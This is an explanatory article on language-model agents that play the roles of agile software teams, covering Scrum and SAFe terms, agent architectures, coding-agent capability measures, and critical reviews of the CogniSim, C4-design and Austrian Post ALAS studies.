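# Language-model agents in the roles of an agile software team

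## Agile teams, SAFe and language-model agents

Since 2023 researchers and companies have built systems in which several language models divide up the work of a software team. One model, instructed to act as product owner, writes requirements, another writes code, and another tests it. The group follows an agile process such as Scrum or the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe). Some of these systems are research simulations, while others run inside companies, connected to real issue trackers and real code. They combine terms from agile development, which took its name from a 2001 manifesto, with terms from the much newer field of language-model agents, which developed separately.

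### One backlog item, from wish to release

Agile development is a family of methods in which a team builds software in short rounds and shows users working results after each one, instead of fixing the whole specification at the start. Scrum is the best known, and the quickest way to learn its terms is to follow one piece of work through it.

Suppose a public library wants to let borrowers renew loans on its website. Someone writes this as a user story, a short description of a function from the user's point of view: "As a borrower, I want to renew a loan online so that I don't have to phone the desk." The story joins the product backlog, the ordered list of remaining work on the product. The story doesn't specify how renewals should work, so the team adds acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work must meet. In this case, a renewal must add three weeks, the site must refuse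 it if another borrower has reserved the book, and the borrower must receive a confirmation by e-mail.

In backlog refinement, the team clarifies, splits, estimates and orders its backlog items before anyone starts coding them. A developer might ask whether the three weeks run from today or from the old due date, and the team might move the e-mail into its own story. Teams usually estimate in story points, a relative unit of effort. If the team gave the author-search page two points last month and expects the renewal page to take somewhat more than twice the work, the renewal page gets five. Points are only comparable within one team. They do not convert into hours, and another team might give the same renewal page three points.

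The item then enters a sprint, a fixed period of one to four weeks in which the team completes the items it has chosen. Developers write the code and its tests and submit them as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it is added to the shared code. At the sprint review, the team shows the renewal page to the librarians, who may well ask for something new, and the team adds that request to the backlog. The team can release the page to the public immediately or wait for a better time.

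Scrum has three accountabilities. The Product Owner is accountable for the product's value and decides the order of the backlog. The Developers, a term that includes testers and designers, do the work of the sprint. The Scrum Master looks after the process, coaches the team and removes obstacles, but does not assign tasks. Builders of agent teams often add a separate tester or a project manager, roles that Scrum does not have.

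Scrum describes a single small team. SAFe, which Dean Leffingwell first published in 2011, is for organisations in which many teams build one product. Its basic unit is the Agile Release Train, a group of teams, typically totalling 50 to 125 people, that plan and deliver together. The train works in Program Increments (PIs), called Planning Intervals in recent versions of SAFe, which last roughly eight to twelve weeks and contain several sprints. Each PI opens with PI Planning, an event of about two days where the teams compare their plans and mark where one team must wait for another. If the renewal page needs a change in a catalogue service that a different team maintains, the two teams should find out at PI Planning.

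The Release Train Engineer does for the train roughly what the Scrum Master does for a team, and the System Architect sets the teams' shared technical direction. Each PI ends with the Inspect and Adapt workshop, where participants review the integrated system and the measurements, trace the worst problems to their causes and add improvements to the next plan. SAFe is well suited to simulation because so many of its roles and events are written down. The CogniSim system simulates it with manager, executor, quality checker and methodology reviewer agents.

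### What makes a language model an agent

Almost every step in the library example produces text, including the story, the criteria, the code and the review comments. A language model can read and write all of this, but by itself it returns one answer and stops. An agent is a language model run in a loop, with instructions and often tools, so that it can take several steps towards a goal.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (He, Treude and Lo, 2024), a survey of 71 studies, represents an agent as a tuple ⟨L, O, M, P, A, R⟩. L is the language model, O is the objective, and M is the memory of earlier steps and feedback. P is perception, which covers any input the agent receives. A is the set of actions available to the agent, and R is a "rethink" step in which the model evaluates the result of an action before the agent takes the next one.

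An ordinary program runs the loop. It first sends the model the renewal story, a list of tools and a set of instructions, including a role prompt (the part that tells the agent which job to do). The model's output is a request to open the file that handles loans. The program opens the file, adds its contents to the record and sends the whole record back. The next output might be an edit, and the one after that a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the record so the model can use it to correct the code. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is finished or when the program reaches a limit on steps or cost. A coding agent is an agent with tools to read, write and run code in a repository, which holds a project's files and their history.

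A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or files while working on one task. He et al. add a second component, the orchestration platform, their term for the software that routes messages and assigns work.

### How builders connect the agents

The simplest arrangement is a fixed sequence, in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Dong and colleagues built an early and much-cited example with an analyst that plans, a coder that writes the code and a tester that checks it. The sequence is easy to follow and debug, but an error in the plan passes to the later agents unless the builder provides a way to send work back to an earlier agent.

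Some systems pair two agents that work through dialogue. In INTERVENOR, described by He and colleagues, an agent called the Code Learner writes a program and compiles it. If compilation fails, a Code Teacher agent analyses the bug report and the faulty code and returns repair instructions, and the Learner tries again. PairCoder is modelled on human pair programming, with a navigator agent that plans and a driver agent that writes and refines the code.

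Larger systems tend to use an orchestrator, an agent that breaks a goal into subtasks, assigns them to other agents and monitors progress. It can save time by running independent subtasks in parallel. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with MegaAgent in which seven agents developed a game in 800 seconds when groups of tasks could run in parallel, and in 4,505 seconds when they ran one after another. Bug fixing offers less room for parallel work because a repair has to be made before it can be checked.

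Builders also combine these arrangements. For example, Sami and colleagues built a system for user stories in which a product owner agent writes the stories, a quality assurance agent looks for weaknesses and risks, and a developer agent ranks the stories by technical feasibility. A manager agent decides the final order after a discussion among all four agents.

### Why copy a human team?

Dividing work by role is the most common design in this field. Cai and colleagues examined 106 papers, most of them from before the end of 2024, and found agents with distinct roles in 49 (46.2%). In 31 papers (29.2%), the designers gave imitating human working processes as a reason for their design. Imitation alone is a weak reason. Human teams divide work partly because no one person has the time or training to do everything, and it is far from obvious that a language model has the same limits.

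There are better arguments for giving each agent a single task. Tang and Runkler (2026), in *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering*, argue that builders can tune such an agent to its task and upgrade it later without changing the others. A tester's prompt can cover edge cases in more detail than a prompt that also has to cover architecture, style and documentation.

A model's context is the text it has in front of it at each step. Long records cost money to process and make the relevant lines harder to find. In MAGIS, a system for resolving reported software issues, a repository custodian agent picks out the files that might matter before a manager agent assigns the coding. Cai and colleagues point out that this filtering saves money only if running it once costs less than having several later agents process the same irrelevant code.

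The argument for separate checking relies most on the analogy with people. He and colleagues liken agents that examine each other's output to code review, and expect this to catch faults early. According to Cai and colleagues, early code reviews in MetaGPT, a system that models a whole software company, missed errors, and its designers responded by letting the engineer agent write and run unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) and revise the code when a test failed. This repaired the process with evidence from running the program, gathered by the same agent that had written the code.

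When one model plays all five roles, every role has the same training and the same blind spots. In the library example, a model that takes "three weeks" to mean three weeks from today when it writes the renewal code may read the phrase the same way when it writes the test, so the test would pass even if that reading is wrong. Agreement among five copies of a model is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who learned their trade in different places. Tang and Runkler are generally enthusiastic about multi-agent systems, but they concede that current agents only simulate generic roles, such as developer or product manager, and lack the expertise for narrower ones, such as security auditing.

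Separate roles may still help. A tester agent that sees the acceptance criteria but not the code cannot copy the coder's misreading of them, though it may make the same mistake independently. Developers can also use different models for different roles. *Impact of LLMs on Team Collaboration in Software Development* (Dhanuka, 2025) reports that the analyst, coder and tester agents of Dong and colleagues achieved success rates up to 30–47% higher than a single model working alone. But the three agents also used more model calls and had chances to revise, so the gain may come as much from revision as from the division of roles. Separating these effects requires a comparison with a single agent that has the same tools and budget. Tang and Runkler note that existing benchmarks mostly test individual tasks and often don't measure cooperation at all.

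### How capable coding agents are at the end of 2026

Many of the systems that made role division popular ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. The field's progress since then is easiest to see in the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans typically need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

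To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, six runs each. For every model METR fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading h as the time an agent can work unattended, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does a model with a two-hour horizon succeed on every two-hour task half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes; on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded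 on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried the same tasks.

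Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. Running that trend back from a one-hour time horizon in March 2025 gives a rough estimate of five or six minutes for GPT-4 at its release in March 2023, around a three-hundredth of the present figure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so small differences in ability shift a horizon in that range a good deal. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human timings could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Errors of that size are too small to explain a gap of several hundred times.

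GPT-3.5 is older still. When METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January on a larger set of tasks, it cited GPT-3.5 as an example of a model that would need significant changes to the software through which models call tools. So a score from a GPT-3.5 agent team is a historical record. The team's advantage over the single agent may also be out of date, if roles helped those models by making up for weaknesses that their successors no longer have.

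The November figures, however, come from self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, and only part of an agile team's work is like that. METR's human times are also closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. Results are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with what OpenAI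 and Google have published about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

The roles in an agent team differ in the same way. A test can check in a second whether the renewal page refuses a reserved book, and the 27-hour figure applies to work of that kind. The Product Owner decides whether the library should build the renewal page before the new search page, which can't be settled by running tests.

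## CogniSim: agents in the roles of a SAFe organisation

CogniSim is a research system from the Warsaw University of Technology in which language-model agents play the roles of a SAFe organisation and carry out its planning events through conversation. Konrad Cinkusz and Jarosław Chudziak introduced it in the two-page *Towards LLM-augmented multiagent systems for agile software engineering* at ASE, a conference on automated software engineering, in October 2024. Two longer papers followed. *Agile Software Management with Cognitive Multi-Agent Systems* (Cinkusz and Chudziak, 2025) described the system for ICAART, a conference on agents and artificial intelligence. *Cognitive Agents Powered by Large Language Models for Agile Software Project Management* (Cinkusz, Chudziak and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz, 2025), in the journal *Electronics*, gave the fullest account and included a table of scores.

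The ASE abstract described an ambitious system that would analyse a problem, propose solutions, build and validate a plan, and coordinate specialised agents that produce documentation and diagrams. It would also simulate different team line-ups so that an organisation could pick the best one. Cinkusz and Chudziak named two techniques for this: "Dynamic Context", which adapts an agent's behaviour to incoming data, and "Theory of Mind", which is meant to let an agent predict what the others will do. The mechanism that Cinkusz and colleagues later described is much simpler and uses neither technique.

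### Four categories of agent

The ASE abstract lists the specialised roles as "developers, executors, quality checkers, and methodology reviewers", but doesn't make clear how an executor differs from a developer. Cinkusz and colleagues clarified this by treating developers as one kind of executor, and they added a category for managers.

| Category | Work | Roles named as examples |
|---|---|---|
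| Manager | Takes high-level decisions, allocates resources, oversees progress | Project Manager, Product Owner |
| Executor | Writes code, tests and documentation | Developer, QA Engineer, Technical Writer |
| Quality checker | Reviews code, runs tests, compares output with the requirements | None |
| Methodology reviewer | Monitors adherence to the agile process and suggests improvements | None |

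The CogniSim paper also maps agents to three SAFe roles, the Release Train Engineer, the Product Owner and the System Architect, but places only the Product Owner in a category. The other two probably count as managers. CogniSim's manager agents coordinate executors and quality checkers into a "virtual" Agile Release Train, much as a Release Train Engineer does, and a System Architect directs technical work that others carry out. The methodology reviewer has no exact counterpart, but it resembles a Scrum Master who watches the process without coaching or removing obstacles.

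Quality checkers are the category furthest from ordinary practice. In most agile teams developers review each other's code, whereas CogniSim's scheme assigns code review to a separate kind of agent. The scheme isn't quite consistent, though. Testing appears under both executors and quality checkers, and in the paper's description of the system's layers, the Development Team agent also reviews code.

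### How a simulation runs

CogniSim has three layers. The bottom layer is the language model. Cinkusz and colleagues give GPT, BERT and T5 as examples, though their simulations use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The middle layer combines the software through which agents exchange messages with outside systems such as Jira (an issue tracker), Microsoft Azure and GitHub. The top layer contains the role agents. A Product Owner agent prioritises the backlog, a DevOps Engineer agent looks after the pipeline that builds and releases the code, and a Development Team agent implements features.

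CogniSim's connection to outside systems seems to be mostly a plan. Both longer papers leave compatibility with issue trackers and release pipelines to future work, and the only agent definition that Cinkusz and colleagues print in full has no access to either.

That definition is for an agent named Alex in the Product Management role. In SAFe, Product Management decides what a whole train should build, while each Product Owner looks after a single team's backlog. The definition is a JSON file, a plain-text list of named fields. One field holds a prompt template with gaps for an analysis of the client, feedback from the solution architect and an instruction. The template's system message instructs the model to act as a product management professional and follow seven steps: study the two inputs, define a product vision, draw up a road map and objectives for the next PI, explain the business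 context, consult the Product Owners and the architect, communicate the plan, and choose success measures. Other fields select the model (gpt-3.5-turbo), set its temperature to 0 (temperature controls how random its wording is), and allow a single tool, the web search service Tavily.

Alex therefore differs from a System Architect agent only in a page or so of text and settings. This makes it easy to try out a new team, since anyone who can edit the file can add a role without changing the program. But a role description can include tasks that the agent is unable to do. For example, Alex's step six is to "communicate the strategic plan to all stakeholders", but Alex has no tool for sending anything to anyone outside the simulation.

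A second file sets the model, the temperature, the number of iterations and the agents that take part in the run. The program fills the gaps in the templates and starts the conversation. It adds each reply to the message history, and a selection function picks the next speaker. That agent's model then produces a reply from its role prompt and the history. The function can alternate between speakers, choose one at random or give the turn to a particular agent. Experimenters can let an agent see the whole history or only part of it, such as the last three messages. When the run reaches its limit, the program saves the dialogue as a web page and as plain text, along with an error log and a copy of the settings, so that others can repeat the run.

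SAFe uses "iteration" as another word for a sprint, but in CogniSim's settings it means a turn in the conversation. A run of 50 iterations is therefore an exchange of about 50 messages.

Cinkusz and colleagues simulated six phases of a PI:

1. preparation for PI Planning
2. PI Planning itself
3. Iteration Execution, in which the teams do their sprints
4. the Inspect and Adapt workshop
5. the Innovation and Planning iteration, a sprint that SAFe reserves for experiments and for preparing the next PI
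6. the PI System Demo, at which the train shows its integrated work

The agents differ from phase to phase. For PI Planning, Cinkusz and Chudziak print the prompt of a Business Analyst agent, which has to break features down into user stories, write acceptance criteria, and identify dependencies and risks. (Austrian Post has tested refinement of this sort with practitioners.)

### What the agents wrote

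Cinkusz and colleagues print excerpts from two of these phases. In the first, from the preparation for PI Planning, Alex asks the System Architect agent, John, how a Bayesian network could improve real-time trading decisions on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. A Bayesian network is a model of how the probabilities of several events depend on each other. John's next four messages are all questions, though one would expect an outline from the architect. He asks what historical data the team should use and how far back it should go, how the team should define the network's structure, how it would learn the parameters, and how it would handle uncertainty. John thanks someone for explaining, though the excerpt contains no explanation. Alex then asks for a consolidated list of tasks, roles and next steps. John announces the final plan, but the excerpt ends before the plan begins.

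Editing may be partly to blame, since the messages are shortened for print. The questions are reasonable for a planning meeting, but only the missing plan would have shown whether the meeting achieved anything.

The excerpt from Iteration Execution is weaker. In each of its four messages, an agent roughly describes its own job. The UX Designers' message is that UX Designers collaborate with the Development Team to refine designs, and the System Team's is that the System Team supports the integration and testing environments. The DevOps Engineer's message is phrased as an order ("As the DevOps Engineer, ensure CI/CD pipelines support integration"), so the model apparently repeated part of its instructions instead of carrying them out. The Development Team's message is that the team focuses on user stories, but none of the four messages names a particular story, defect or line of code.

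Team members write differently during a sprint. In the library example, a tester might write that the renewal page accepts a reserved book if the borrower clicks twice, and a developer might reply that the fix has to wait for the catalogue team. Such exchanges require a program that can fail. The agents in the excerpt have nothing to report on, so they describe who they are instead.

### Six runs and their scores

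To find out how the settings affect the result, Cinkusz and colleagues changed the model, the length of the conversation, the temperature and the list of agents. These are the six runs they report:

| Run | Model | Iterations | Temperature | Agents | Unique content (%) | Diversity | Completion | Sentiment stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 10 | 0.7 | Product Management, System Architect | 100.00 | 0.45 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
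| 2 | GPT-4 | 10 | 0.7 | Product Management, System Architect | 100.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 0.7 | Product Management, System Architect | 83.67 | 0.43 | 50.00 | 100.00 |
| 4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 10 | 0.5 | Product Management, System Architect | 11.11 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| 5 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 10 | 0.9 | Product Management, System Architect | 33.33 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
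| 6 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 10 | 0.7 | Product Management, System Architect, Development Team | 100.00 | 0.63 | 50.00 | 33.33 |

The paper describes the four measures briefly and gives no formulas. Unique content is the share of output that doesn't repeat earlier output, and diversity is how broad the content is. Completion concerns task execution, and sentiment stability is how even the emotional tone is.

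Completion is the score that matters most for a project team, and it was 0 or 50 in every run, never 100. These values would fit a checklist of two items, of which the agents met one or none, but this is a guess. The GPT-4 run scored 0, although GPT-4 was the stronger model and had the highest diversity score. Adding a Development Team agent in run 6 left completion at 50, and using five times as many turns in run 3 didn't raise it either.

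Unique content fell from 100 at a temperature of 0.7 to 11 at 0.5 and 33 at 0.9. The drop at the lower temperature makes some sense, since less random wording should mean more repetition. There is no obvious reason why raising the temperature should also make the agents repeat themselves.

Unique content is very probably the share of messages that differ enough from the preceding message, with a threshold that Cinkusz and Chudziak don't state. They published code that compares each message with the one before it, so a conversation of ten messages yields nine comparisons. One in nine is 11.11% and three in nine is 33.33%. A conversation of 50 messages yields 49 comparisons, and 41 in 49 is 83.67%, exactly the score of run 3. If this reading is right, the fall from 100 to 11 comes down to eight messages in one short conversation, and a single repetitive stretch could produce it. With only one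 reported run per setting, nobody can tell the effect of temperature from chance.

The agents in the table cover only two of CogniSim's four categories. Product Management and the System Architect direct work, and the Development Team carries it out, but none of the six runs included a quality checker or a methodology reviewer. The comparison of team line-ups, one of the original aims, is only between runs 1 and 6.

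### "Ready" and "not ready"

The published code deserves a closer look, because similarity scores of this kind are an easy and tempting way to grade a conversation between agents. It uses scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, and it works in three steps. First it removes stop words, common words such as "the" and "of" that supposedly carry little meaning. Then it turns each message into a list of numbers, one for each remaining word. By scikit-learn's default formula, each number is the word's count in the message multiplied by

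ln((1 + n) / (1 + d)) + 1,

where n is the number of messages and d is the number of messages that contain the word, so rarer words weigh more. Finally the code computes the cosine similarity of neighbouring messages a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they contain the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common.

A developer agent might send the message "The payment API is ready" or "The payment API is not ready". The stop list in scikit-learn's *stop_words.py*, as of release 0.18, contains "the", "is" and "not". The first step removes these words, which leaves "payment", "api" and "ready" in both messages. Since each word occurs in both, each has a weight of ln(3/3) + 1 = 1, and both messages become (1, 1, 1). The product a · b is 3 and each length is √3, so the similarity is 3/3 = 1. The code rates the two messages as identical, although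 the second could delay a release.

Replacing "is not" with "isn't" lowers the similarity to about 0.78, because scikit-learn splits the word at the apostrophe and keeps "isn", which is missing from the stop list. The code can also give too low a score to statements with similar meanings. "Payments work now" means much the same as "The payment API is ready", but their similarity is 0 because the code treats "payments" and "payment" as unrelated words.

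Nothman, Qin and Yurchak had already warned about this stop list in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (2018). They examined 52 English lists and found that most remove "not" and that users often apply such lists blindly. Scikit-learn's maintainers could not justify their choice of list and did not know how it had been compiled. The list also removes "system", which Nothman and colleagues single out as a word that carries information and that few other lists remove. Losing it matters in CogniSim's conversations, where a System Architect talks to a System Team.

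A better stop list, or a language model that compares meanings, could fix all this, but not the deeper problem that novelty is different from teamwork. Good teams repeat themselves when it helps. A tester reads the acceptance criteria back to the Product Owner, for example, or a developer confirms a date, and these messages would lower the score. A conversation in which nobody does any work can also score well. The job descriptions from Iteration Execution do, because each role has its own vocabulary. Without stop words, the first two messages in that excerpt share only the word "development".

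### Claims and evidence

In their abstract, Cinkusz and colleagues report "measurable improvements" in task completion times, the quality of deliverables and the coherence of communication. In the case study they add that the agents took significantly less time than human-managed processes, but they give no times for either. In the conclusion they take most of this back, writing that the gains are now "preliminary high-level opportunities" and leaving rigorous measurement and comparison with human teams to later research. The word "now" suggests that they toned down the conclusion during review and left the abstract unchanged. They did submit a revised version on 21 December 2024, a week before publication, but the published text doesn't explain the mismatch.

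Other claims also lack support in the paper. The authors write that task completion stayed stable as they added agents and made projects more complex, but every run in their table has only two or three agents. They list code coverage and cyclomatic complexity (a count of the independent paths through a program) among their measures of quality, but report no values for either. They credit GPT-4 with well-structured code and documentation, and lower temperatures with precision and reliability, but the GPT-4 run and the run at the lowest temperature both have a completion score of 0. They also report that agents in Iteration Execution delivered code and matching tests for a payment API. This may well be true, since GPT-4 could write such code in 2024, but the paper includes neither the code nor a record of anyone running it.

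Cinkusz and Chudziak write that the agents often matched or exceeded human analysts in evaluating features and assessing risks. The paper has no figures for this comparison and doesn't specify who the analysts were, how many took part or how the answers were judged. They also write that the agents learn from feedback and improve over time. The agent definition for Alex has no mechanism for this. The message history carries information from one turn to the next but doesn't change the underlying model.

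The papers do support the smaller claim that SAFe's roles and events can be written down as configuration files, and that a 2023 language model will then hold a conversation that sounds roughly like a planning meeting. Cinkusz and colleagues acknowledge that the agents did worse in open-ended phases such as Inspect and Adapt than in structured ones. This is plausible, because PI Planning has a known list of outputs, while a team in an Inspect and Adapt workshop has to find out what went wrong in a PI, and a simulation may have no PI in which anything really went wrong.

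Newer models would surely produce better conversations, but the experiment would be no more informative unless the measures changed too. A stronger test would be to give a group of agents and an experienced human team the same features and constraints, then have reviewers count the dependencies each plan missed without knowing which group wrote it.

### Limits and human oversight

Cinkusz and colleagues call human oversight "indispensable" for strategic decisions and for problems that require an understanding of context. They think agents should take over routine work and large volumes of data. They warn that language models can misread ambiguous or culturally specific requirements, and that biases in the training data can affect how an agent prioritises tasks. For example, an agent could repeatedly place one group of users' needs low in the backlog, and the resulting order would still look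 normal. They also call for encryption, access controls, compliance with data protection law and transparency about how the system reaches its decisions. Cinkusz and Chudziak name larger projects, unexpected changes and smooth cooperation between people and agents as further problems.

This is sensible but general, since neither paper specifies which decisions a person must approve or when. The simulation file has fields for the model, the temperature, the number of turns and the agents, but none for human sign-off. That does no harm in a closed simulation, but once the planned links to Jira and GitHub are in place, a manager agent's decision could change a real team's work.

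### A later test with a single-agent baseline

Chudziak's group ran a better-controlled experiment on a related task the following year. In *Collaborative LLM Agents for C4 Software Architecture Design Automation*, Szczepanik and Chudziak (2025) test whether a team of role agents designs software better than a single agent. They cite the *Electronics* paper as evidence that agents can follow methods designed for human engineers.

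C4 diagrams show a software system at four levels of detail: its context, containers (programs and databases), the components inside them, and the code. The agents produced the first three, with a different team discussing each level. A Product Owner, a Business Analyst and a Lead Software Architect discussed the context. An architect, a lead developer, a DevOps specialist and a security specialist discussed the containers. The agents spoke in a fixed rotation for one or three rounds. A technical writer agent then summarised the discussion, an architect agent turned the summary into structured data, and another agent drew the diagram. In the baseline, a single agent replaced the discussion and the later steps stayed the same.

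Szczepanik and Chudziak tried this on five project briefs, one of them for a library management system, and with four models. Ordinary programs checked whether the diagrams compiled and whether names were consistent. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the content. With GPT-4o the results were as follows:

| Measure | Single agent | Team, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams that compile | 80% | 100% |
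| Consistent naming | 61% | 8% |
| Agreement with the brief | 52% | 34% |
| Clarity (1–5) | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Feasibility (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Tokens used | about 40,000 | about 500,000 |

Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. The team used more than twelve times as many as the single agent and produced a design that the judge rated lower. With each of the other three models, the single agent also did better on clarity and agreement with the brief. It did better on feasibility with every model except GPT-4o mini. The teams' diagrams, however, compiled more often with three of the models. The teams also usually identified more components, though with Gemini 1.5 Flash they found far fewer than the single agent.

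Judging by the naming score, a practical cause is that agents sharing only a conversation kept inventing new names for the same part of the system. Szczepanik and Chudziak suggest giving them a common glossary. CogniSim's agents also share a conversation, so they would presumably have the same problem in a longer project.

These results also have weaknesses. Nobody compared the judge's ratings with those of human architects, and the authors found the ratings noisy at times. They also found that small changes in the wording of prompts changed the output a lot, and that a more carefully built single agent might have done even better. Still, the experiment could have favoured the team, and the authors reported plainly that it didn't.

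According to the CogniSim paper, the diagrams are not ready for production. It recommends that, in commercial use, engineers be able to inspect, accept or correct every view the agents generate before building on it.

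## Austrian Post: two agents that refine user stories

One of CogniSim's agents was assigned to break features into user stories with acceptance criteria, but CogniSim's designers published no ratings of those stories. *LLM-based agents for automating the enhancement of user story quality* (Zhang, Rayhan and colleagues, 2024) presents a smaller system, the Autonomous LLM-based Agent System (ALAS), and people who work with a backlog every day did rate its stories. In ALAS, a product owner agent and a requirements engineer agent rewrite existing stories. (A requirements engineer finds out and writes down what a system has to do.) The researchers came from Tampere University in Finland and from Austrian Post Group IT, where many teams coordinate their work in Agile Release Trains. The stories were for an app that helps postal workers prepare and deliver parcels.

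### The INVEST criteria

Zhang and colleagues based their questionnaire on INVEST, a checklist that the programmer Bill Wake published in 2003. Its letters stand for six properties of a good story. The definitions below follow *Improving User Story Quality Using LLMs*, an article from the German software research institute Fraunhofer IESE. The examples use the library's renewal page again.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
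|---|---|---|
| Independent | The team can build it without waiting for another unfinished story | Fails if renewals need a log-in page that doesn't exist yet |
| Negotiable | It gives the goal and leaves the solution open | "Renew a loan online" leaves room for discussion; "add a green button at the top right" doesn't |
| Valuable | Users or other stakeholders benefit from it | Borrowers no longer have to phone the desk |
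| Estimable | The team can estimate the work | Fails while nobody knows how the catalogue stores reservations |
| Small | It fits into one sprint | Easier once the confirmation e-mail has its own story |
| Testable | Someone can check whether it works | The site must refuse to renew a reserved book |

These properties sometimes conflict. Every extra acceptance criterion makes a story easier to test, but also longer, and leaves the team less to negotiate. The instruction "Improve this story" is therefore ambiguous, and a rewriter who only adds detail will improve some properties and worsen others.

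### How ALAS works

ALAS runs in two phases. In the preparation phase, people write down everything the agents will need. The agents' task was to make the stories clearer, more complete, more consistent and better aligned with the company's standards. For context, the researchers supplied a list of the app's basic features and a vision statement covering the client's needs, the proposed solution, its benefits and the competition.

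Each agent also has a profile with its role, responsibilities, practical tips and tone of voice. The product owner agent is responsible for business value and priorities, and the requirements engineer agent for the wording and for making sure the acceptance criteria are measurable. The profiles use a dated style of prompting. The requirements engineer's profile includes an instruction to have "level 250" knowledge, where a human has level 10, and a warning that the project could fail if the results are inaccurate. Such lines may affect the style of the answers, but they can't add facts about parcel delivery that the two documents lack.

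The last part of the preparation is a plan. A language model drafted a list of subtasks and assigned each to an agent, and then a Scrum master and a product owner from the company's teams corrected the list to fit how they work. Human review is sensible here because steps are very easy to change before the agents have started. A product owner also has to check the finished stories.

In the conduct phase, the agents take turns. A program builds each prompt by joining pieces of text, according to two formulas:

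Promptᵢ = Profileᵢ + Task + Context + Subtaskᵢ, for 1 ≤ i ≤ k

Promptᵢ = Subtaskᵢ + Responseᵢ₋₁, for i > k

Here k is the number of agents, which is two in ALAS. Prompts 1 and 2 therefore introduce the agents to their roles, the task and the background. From prompt 3 onwards, each prompt consists of a new subtask and the response to the previous prompt. For instance, after the product owner agent explains why a story matters to the postal worker, the next prompt can include that explanation and give the requirements engineer agent the subtask of tightening the acceptance criteria.

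Every response also goes into a shared knowledge base, which begins with the task description and gives later agents the conversation history. Long exchanges exceeded the models' context limits, so the researchers adjusted the prompts and chose versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with larger limits, 16,000 and 128,000 tokens respectively. They set the temperature to 1, which they considered a medium value, and acknowledged that it raises the risk of invented content.

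### Ratings from six teams

The researchers prepared 25 synthetic stories for the delivery app, but practitioners rated only two of them, because a longer questionnaire would have taken them too long. One was about connecting a postal worker's mobile device to a mobile printer. For each story, the practitioners saw the original and two rewrites, one by agents running on GPT-3.5 and one by agents running on GPT-4. They gave each of the six texts an overall rating from 1 to 5. They also rated the four rewrites on seven statements, such as whether the story was the right size and whether its acceptance criteria were measurable.

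Zhang and colleagues report 11 participants in the abstract but 12 responses in the results. The roles they list add up to 12: four developers, two product owners, two testers, a test manager, a Scrum master, a requirements analyst and a train coach. One average rating is 4.25, which is possible with 12 whole-number scores but not with 11, so 12 people probably rated the stories.

| Version | Overall | Right size | Suitable detail | Describes task and goal |
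|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer story, original | 3.33 | – | – | – |
| Printer story, GPT-3.5 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| Printer story, GPT-4 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.58 | 4.08 |
| Other story, original | 2.79 | – | – | – |
| Other story, GPT-3.5 | 3.54 | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.42 |
| Other story, GPT-4 | 3.71 | 3.17 | 3.75 | 4.00 |

All four rewrites were better than the originals, which participants had found ambiguous and vague about business value. GPT-4's versions were fuller and expressed the value more clearly. Its printer story also covered what should happen with several printer connections, which GPT-3.5's version had left unclear. Six participants complained about the length of GPT-4's versions, but seven would still have chosen them for the project. Most participants apparently thought the extra length was worth it, though they might feel differently about a backlog of two hundred such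 stories.

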